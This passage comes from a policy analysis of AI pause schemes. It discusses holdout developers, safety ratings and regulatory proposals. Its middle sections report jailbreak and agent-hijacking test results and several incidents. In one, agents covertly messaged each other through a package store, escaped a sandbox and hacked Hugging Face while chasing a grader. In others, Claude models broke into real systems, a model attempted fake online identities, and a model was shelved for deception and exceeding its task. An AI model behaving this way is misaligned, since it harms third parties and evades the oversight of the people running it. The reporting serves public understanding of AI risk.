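5. **Growth.** E's revenue and spending rise until it counts as a large developer.

The schemes differ in how early they could stop E, and some never would.

| Scheme | First step at which it could stop E |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Raising money, if investors fear public criticism |
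| Contract between companies | Never, unless E signs |
| Mutual auditor | Never, unless E gives the auditor access |
| Export controls on chips | Never, because E is American |
| Safety conditions in cloud contracts | Training, when E rents the chips |
| Law under which a regulator can block training | Training, if the regulator knows about E |
| Law requiring tests before release | Release |
| Law that covers only large developers | Growth |

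A, B and C could agree not to hire one another's staff, but that would not stop anyone from founding E, and it could break antitrust law. They would do better to give their researchers a reason to stay, for example by paying them well for safety work during the pause.

Cloud providers would probably be the first to notice E, when it rented chips from them. California's S.B. 1047, a bill that never became law, would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

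Amodei's November proposals could also stop E during training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei wants government to be able to block an internal training run as well as a release. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. This approach would in principle cover a small company with a dangerous model.

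A rule that reaches E only after release will be too late if E has published the weights.

### Protecting incumbents and exempting small developers

Critics complain that rules like these protect the companies already in front. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and that it boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. Sacks believes the leading closed developers want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

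Even a well-intentioned rule can favour big companies in the way Liu Dian of Fudan University described. If a full set of tests cost every developer $5 million, it would take 0.05% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. A small company might give up training its own models and buy access from Anthropic instead.

Advocates of regulation answer that the rules can leave small developers alone. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal rules should cover only developers who meet both of two conditions:

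- They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. Those few would have the strongest complaint, because they would face the same duties as rivals many times their size. But for most small companies, the exemption is a good answer to the charge.

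It also creates a loophole for E. With $2 billion in the bank, E could spend $900 million a year for more than two years without reaching Anthropic's spending threshold. If it also earned less than $500 million a year, it would stay exempt however dangerous its model became. Exceeding the limit on training computation would not change this, because a developer is covered only if it also meets one of the financial thresholds.

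The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, has a similar gap. It would require a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. To qualify as large, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A company with no sales would not qualify, even if it spent $10 billion. This could apply to Safe Superintelligence, which said when it started that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

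Obernolte's bill closes some other loopholes. Its computing total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so E might have to count the computing used to train the model it downloaded. Releasing a model's weights can count as a change that requires a new risk assessment. Companies under common control have to combine their revenue and spending, so a large developer can't avoid the bill's requirements by splitting itself into small ones. But a paused company could still buy a minority stake in E and profit from work it had promised not to do itself.

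A company that became large on the first day of a three-month pause would have 90 days to publish its safety framework, by which time the pause would be nearly over. Regulators could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so they could not adjust for better algorithms. Anthropic acknowledges that its own limit on computation could become outdated in the same way, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

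A capability threshold would cover E, but someone would have to test small developers' models to see which crossed it, which brings back the cost that the exemption was supposed to remove. As a compromise, the government could run a short screening test free of charge. Cloud providers could report any customer who rented enough chips to train or substantially improve a powerful model, and the government would screen the resulting model before release. Developers whose models passed would have no further obligations. A company whose model failed would have to stop, even if it had only twenty employees and no revenue.

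## Whether developers outside a pause are less cautious

The argument that a pause lets less careful developers take the lead depends on how much less careful they are than the participants. In the earlier example, the pause was harmful only if an outsider running a 20% risk of disaster had more than a one-in-three chance of taking the lead. If the outsider's risk were only 12%, that chance would have to be above 71%.

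Nobody can directly measure the risks a developer is taking. The available evidence covers what companies publish about safety, how well their models resist misuse in tests, and what they do when something goes wrong. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Safety policies and independent grades

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in six areas. The overall scores and the grades for two of those areas appear below.

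| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- |
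| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of about one full grade. Scores among the American companies range from 2.66 to 0.65, a gap nearly twice as large. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused and xAI did not, the American company outside the pause would have a lower score than two of the three Chinese companies.

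The "Safety frameworks" grade is based on the policies that companies publish. The "Current harms" grade depends more on results, including outside safety benchmarks, privacy and serious incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba have not published a framework but scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure in it that ties release decisions to whether a danger threshold has been breached. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

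Signing a pledge is weak evidence of caution. Mistral and Zhipu both signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the institute found that neither had published one.

The index relies mostly on public documents, so a careful but secretive company can look careless. Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The index leaves out Moonshot, probably the most important Chinese outsider, and its evidence stops on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. The institute also takes a side in the debate. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium, and one of the index's 37 headings is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

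Grades can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear gap between the top three companies and the rest, which included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. By July, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The leaders had also retreated on pausing, the commitment most relevant here. Besides the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, the reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier promises to pause and that Meta had weakened its own.

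### Chinese rules and frameworks

Chinese developers publish less about safety partly because their government sets many of the rules. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are binding, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them.

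But the Chinese rules are mostly about other dangers. Regulators' 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, but a chatbot that passes could still help someone break into a company's network. The 2023 rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, so they would not cover an internal experiment like the one that went wrong at OpenAI in July.

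Voluntary Chinese documents address the concerns behind a pause more directly. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for serious risks. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Like the American companies' frameworks, it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. A government-backed framework published that September also discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

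The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American norms. It still concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the regulations they operate under, not their own safety leadership. If so, the Chinese government could make these companies more careful fairly quickly by changing its requirements.

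### How well safeguards hold up in tests

Tests of the models themselves are less favorable to Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and, when used as agents, much easier to hijack with instructions hidden in something they read, such as an email.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, partly by using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks, compared with 5–12% for the American models. The American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so open weights alone probably do not explain the difference.

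DeepSeek's next generation, V4 Pro, was no better. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked it with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, which suggests DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness.

Zhipu did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the company's model in four ways:

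- **Malicious cyber requests.** CAISI asked for help with 30 openly malicious tasks, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way.
- **Building exploits.** On ten longer tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose, the model had to build working attacks on browser software. It never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.
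- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software kept improving, it lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their customers normally face, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without any. The test fairly compares what a criminal could get from each, but not how carefully each company trained its model or what Zhipu's own customers can do. CAISI also describes part of its purpose as advancing American leadership in AI, so its finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking unusually well is more persuasive than it would be from a Chinese source.

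UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. They had switched off the American models' extra filters to measure maximum ability, so the test does not show whether K3's developer, Moonshot, was less careful than its rivals. The results indicate how much damage K3's weak safeguards might allow. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models did so in six and seven.

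An attacker choosing between these models would have to weigh ability against refusals. If the closed model succeeds six times in ten when nothing blocks it, and K3 succeeds once in ten, the attacker does better with K3 only if the closed model's filters stop more than five attempts in six. Good filters might block that many, and the closed model's developer can also ban the attacker's account, which nobody can do to someone running a downloaded copy of K3.

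### The Hugging Face incident

Published policies and refusal tests both favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet the most serious known loss of control over AI agents happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some of those may have been impossible.

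The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages and then use the store to reach the internet.

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first note during a training run.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices the notes and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handle the later security response do not grasp their significance.
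- **5 July:** After the package store crashes, security staff investigate. They later rebuild the store, which wipes the notes, and testing resumes.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **11 July:** Agents exploit unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and start running commands on its servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **19 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems.
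- **21 July:** OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They had worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had found them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

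METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any important removals. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier missed warnings or its planned fixes, so the evidence on how carefully the company behaved comes mostly from OpenAI.

That evidence is mixed. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Just before the attack, the Future of Life Institute had pointed out a related weakness, that OpenAI had used a model widely inside the company before outside testing of it was finished.

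OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

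### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

A contractor's test environment had live internet access by mistake, though Anthropic had told the models it had none. Three models responded differently when they met real targets:

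- Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

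These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. The models did not break out through an unknown flaw or organise a joint attack, and Anthropic had led them to believe everything they saw was simulated. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. But the earliest dated from April, so a company with one of the best safety records had missed a real break-in for about three months.

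Other tests have found similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta has also reported an escape from a test environment. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

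### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI acted before an incident by cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and the other of reporting what it had done.

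Scrapping Astra 6.1 is the closest OpenAI has come to an evaluation-triggered pause, because test results caused the decision. But OpenAI chose its own threshold, stopped one release rather than all training, and did not oblige any rival to follow. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects to leaving such decisions to a private business. The next company to get a bad result might release the model anyway.

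OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed about when to slow down. Anthropic had the better grade in July, but in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. By the end of November, Anthropic was itself holding back new models. Even between the two most likely participants, which company is more cautious depends on the month and the decision.

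### Why a clean record proves little

Chinese developers have disclosed few comparable incidents. The Future of Life Institute mentions one at Alibaba, in which an AI agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought the company handled it properly. A company may disclose few incidents because it is careful, because it does not look for them, or because it keeps them quiet.

Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year. One finds and publishes eight, and the other publishes one. The first looks eight times as dangerous, although it is doing more to prevent the next incident. Anthropic found its three cases only by searching more than 140,000 runs. A pause scheme that punished developers for each incident they disclosed would discourage them from searching.

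Less capable models also have fewer opportunities to escape. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in browser software, it never turned one into an attack that let it run any code it chose. The most capable models did this 20 times on average. Moonshot may have avoided an incident like the Hugging Face one only because its models were not yet good enough at hacking.

A fairer comparison would look at companies when their models were equally capable. The tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 come close, since CAISI rated the model's hacking ability about level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the American models in the safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 still answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. But nobody has published an equally good comparison of how Chinese and American companies supervise their agents internally, the kind of supervision that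 failed at OpenAI.

### Misuse and loss of control

The claim that developers outside a pause are less careful about misuse by criminals or terrorists is well supported if they publish their weights, however carefully they train their models. This applies to Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, but also to Mistral and to OpenAI when it released gpt-oss. A developer outside the pause that keeps its weights private can add filters and ban users, whichever country it is in.

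The greatest risk of losing control of AI may currently come from developers likely to join a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic run some of the most capable models, often before release and with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. An internal research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so keeping its weights private did not prevent the attack. A pause by these companies would reduce this risk even if every Chinese developer carried on.

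That advantage shrinks as outsiders catch up. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. When they do, an outsider's internal precautions will matter as much as OpenAI's did in July. The Future of Life Institute credits Zhipu with some protection against threats from its own internally used models, but found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Outsiders can copy the fixes OpenAI has published, but a company short of chips has more reason to skip the monitoring.

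How much an outsider can undo a pause depends partly on which test the participants' model failed. If the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a Chinese company that later published an equally capable model would make that help available to anyone, however well the company supervised its own staff and agents. If the model kept escaping its test environment, an outsider six months behind might not face the same problem until the participants had learned how to contain such a model.

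## Public pressure and government requirements as ways to reach holdouts

A developer that never agreed to pause may still stop if it would otherwise lose customers, staff or goodwill. If it can put up with those losses, only a government can make it stop.

### How pressure is meant to build

In the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers publish short summaries of their tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a frontier model. Other researchers then have a "public commentary period" to examine the results and object. If the objections are serious enough, they put pressure on the developer and its rivals to stop.

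In the four-company example, A would announce that its model can break into corporate networks, and B and C would visibly stop similar work. Reporters would then ask D whether its model can do the same, and why D is still training. D couldn't avoid these questions by refusing to run tests. Alaga and Schuett thought even a developer with no test results might come under heavy pressure once people knew about the danger and saw others pausing.

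There is some reason to hope that public pressure could persuade holdouts to pause. Public expectations can change faster than contracts or laws, and a single incident might cause enough outrage to change them. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

But they also listed several ways the pressure could fail:

- Money, prestige or national interest may matter more to a developer than criticism.
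- If pauses are rare, the media will move on to other subjects.
- Developers can try to turn public opinion against the scheme.
- If a very profitable model emerges during a pause, a developer may decide that selling it is worth the damage to its reputation.
- A company can keep its results private, or choose tests that its model will pass.

As a pause goes on, public attention fades while D's reward for being the only company with a new model grows, so pressure is more likely to delay D by a few weeks than to hold it back for a year. Alaga and Schuett preferred their three other versions to this one, and recommended public pressure mainly as a way to reach those versions.

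### Recruits, customers and investors

Amodei describes a quieter kind of pressure, part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

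The account is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't say what X was or which companies changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic. That would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so rivals that matched them would still not be safe.

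A pause also asks much more of a rival than most workplace practices do. A rival can hire a few more safety researchers without giving up any revenue, but it would lose revenue if it stopped training its best model. Amodei says the leading company has the most influence over the others. If Anthropic paused long enough to lose its lead, its example would have less influence just when it needed others to follow.

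Staff can press their own employers too. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the people behind the July statement worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Those companies risk losing staff who want a slowdown. A company whose staff didn't sign faces less of that risk and may attract researchers who are tired of waiting at the others.

Customers could refuse to buy from a developer that ignores a pause, but they also want the best available model, and during a pause the holdout may be the only company selling a new one. Investors face a similar choice. Alaga and Schuett thought investors would stand by the leading companies if they paused together, because the alternative was lower returns from weaker companies. That argument is less convincing when the holdout is only a month or two behind the leaders.

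A little evidence suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay. On 30 November Anthropic, by then a listed company, announced that it would put off training its next generation of models for at least six weeks. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price doesn't show how investors would react to a long pause while a rival kept going.

### From the 2023 letter to the September endorsements

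The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium attracted tens of thousands of signatures. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company paused, and thinks none could be confident that the others would follow.

Pressure between companies seemed to work much better in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Parekh notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. This time a leading company had made the request, and it had already promised to give outside evaluators access.

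Agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to slowing down, however. A company can sincerely want limits for everyone and still race until it gets them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the September call. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven weeks later the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. AI that improves AI is what Amodei most wants to slow down. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits the next day.

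Besides endorsing the idea, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. But it didn't disclose this until the end of November, too late for the pause to influence anyone who didn't already know about it.

### Who kept the Seoul promises

Written pledges are easier to check. Sixteen companies initially signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, and a few more joined later. They had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The table compares eight of the original signatories with those that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

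| Seoul signatory | Had published a framework by June 2026 | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | No |

Six of the eight companies published a framework, including xAI, which people often expect to refuse to cooperate. The deadline seems to have had some effect on xAI, which published a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and released it in August after critics pointed out that it was late. Mistral and Zhipu suffered no obvious penalty for missing the deadline.

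Publishing a safety framework was the easiest commitment for companies to meet, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept its promise to hold back models that are too risky. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing a model before publishing full details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no independent body had the authority to settle the dispute.

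DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed neither document.

### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, whereas the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer appears on the Dutch list. The declaration remains open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

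The declaration is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training. A company that kept this promise could pause, but the declaration doesn't specify when it should. It sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak.

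Google and Meta stayed out of an agreement that would have required very little of them. They may have had legal or political reasons, since their government didn't sign either. Still, if public pressure could not get them to accept these terms, it is unlikely to persuade them to stop a training run.

### Why pressure works unevenly

Public pressure works best on companies that sell to cautious customers, compete for safety-minded staff and answer to a government that takes the risks seriously. Holdouts are likely to be companies that don't meet all of these conditions.

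Many people who use Moonshot's models run their own copy or use one hosted by another company, so an American boycott would barely affect them. Moonshot also recruits mainly in China, where employees have less freedom to organise a public protest. A candidate who turned down Anthropic's rivals in San Francisco would put no pressure on Moonshot.

Chinese companies care a great deal about what their own government thinks, but criticism from abroad could backfire. Chinese state media already describe the slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, so a company that gave in to American critics could look disloyal. Chinese scientists or regulators would be more persuasive if they came to share the critics' concern.

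American holdouts can also find political support. President Trump's adviser David Sacks told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A company that ignored a pause could cite him in its defense. A company's ownership can protect it from shareholder pressure too. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can complain about its policy but can't change it.

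xAI's experience in January 2026 shows the difference between criticism and government action. People were using its Grok model to make sexualised images of real women and children. After a public outcry, the company limited image-making on its social network X to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, British and Californian authorities opened investigations, and within days X announced much tighter limits on editing pictures of real people. Criticism may have prompted the governments to act, but the larger change came after they did.

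### How a government backstop would work

Antitrust law limits how far participants can jointly retaliate against a company that refuses to pause. This is one reason to involve governments, because, as Felstead points out, obeying a statute does not count as a conspiracy among competitors.

The legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would work roughly like this:

1. **Testing.** Every frontier developer has to hire an outside auditor to test its models for dangerous capabilities.
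2. **Stopping.** A developer whose model fails must pause and tell the regulator immediately.
3. **Alerting others.** The regulator informs the other developers and asks them to suspend similar work.
4. **Investigation.** The auditor finds out what went wrong, with the developer's help and under the regulator's supervision.
5. **Penalties.** The regulator can investigate companies that disobey and fine them.
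6. **Resumption.** The regulator decides when work can restart, after hearing the auditor's recommendation.

The third step matters most for a holdout, but the word "asks" is too weak. D could refuse because its own model has not failed a test. To serve as a backstop, the scheme would have to let the regulator order D to stop. D would probably challenge the order in court by arguing that its model wasn't similar to A's, and unless the law defined "similar" in advance, the dispute could last longer than the pause.

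Testing is only useful if the developer releases the model that the auditor tested. The version of GPT-4 that ARC Evals examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and having the computing provider check that the released model matches it. Even then, a developer could fine-tune the model after release, so some changes would require a new test.

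Fines have to be large to deter cheating. Suppose D expects to make an extra $500 million by training through a three-month pause. A $1 million fine would be trivial. If D's annual revenue is $10 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, and D would still gain $200 million. A 10% fine would be $1 billion, which deters D only if it expects at least an even chance of paying. Blocking the model's release is a stronger penalty because it removes much of the revenue that made cheating worthwhile, though D could still use the model internally.

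The regulator has its own incentives. Alaga and Schuett worry that the government might expect it to go easy on the industry, or that companies might lobby for weak rules. It might also be too slow to let work resume, since people will blame it more readily for a disaster than for a delay. An agency worried about China could instead let work resume too soon. Publishing the conditions for resumption in advance would help with both problems.

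### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Anthropic compared frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they can carry passengers. It proposed outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. By November, Amodei also wanted the law to cover what companies do before release. Parekh summarises the five principles in his essay:

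1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the models. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
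3. **Embedded evaluators.** The outside evaluators in Amodei's September plan would become a legal requirement.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

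Parekh describes the second and fifth together as close to "a license to train". They would let a regulator stop D even if D had never joined a pause and had no plans to sell the model. The fifth also comes closest to an evaluation-triggered pause, because who has to stop would depend on measured capabilities.

The speed limit would slow companies without stopping them. Suppose a leading company normally produces a much stronger model every six months and immediately uses it to develop the next. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using it would add at most two or three months to each cycle. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model. But if every wait added the full two or three months, a foreign rival three months behind and not bound by the rule could catch up within one or two generations. A rival six and a half months behind would need between two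 and four.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would give developers further behind some room to catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is milder, and the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In an essay published the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the proposal gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement. A holdout could ignore the limits as easily as a voluntary pause.

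### Objections from Sacks and Mowshowitz

Sacks has made two main criticisms. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation to serve their own interests.

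The first criticism is partly right. Anthropic delayed its next model and moved more than 100 people to safety work without a law requiring it to. But its restraint doesn't bind anyone else. As Constantin reports, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that can safely give up weeks but not a year has good reason to ask for a law that its rivals must also obey.

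The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, and much depends on who sets the thresholds and whether small developers are exempt. Alaga and Schuett also warn of capture, but they expect companies to push for rules that are too weak. The same companies could lobby for strict entry requirements for newcomers and lenient treatment for themselves.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is too optimistic. Amodei bases his principles on the belief that companies can make the risks very small through careful work and a moderate slowdown. If AI turns out to be much harder to control, all the companies' safety plans could fail even if evaluators confirmed that every company had followed its plan. A three-month wait would then be far too short.

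They agree that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable in court for harm they cause. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone is not enough, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and a company that caused a large enough disaster could never pay for it.

### What was already law

As of December 2026, no US statute let a regulator pause frontier training because a model had failed a danger test. The table covers the United States and the European Union.

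| Requirement or power | Already in force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | California and the EU | A US federal requirement |
| Test the most capable models for severe risks | The EU | Mandatory outside testing in the US |
| Block or withdraw a model | The EU; in the US, only through powers meant for other purposes | A US agency with a defined process |
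| Stop a training run after a failed test | Neither | Amodei's second and fifth principles |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Neither | 60 to 90 days, under Amodei's fourth principle |
| Decide when paused training can resume | Neither | The legal version of the 2023 scheme |

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic also supported transparency bills that passed in New York and Illinois. These laws could expose a company that broke its own promise to pause, but they don't require any company to make one.

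The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

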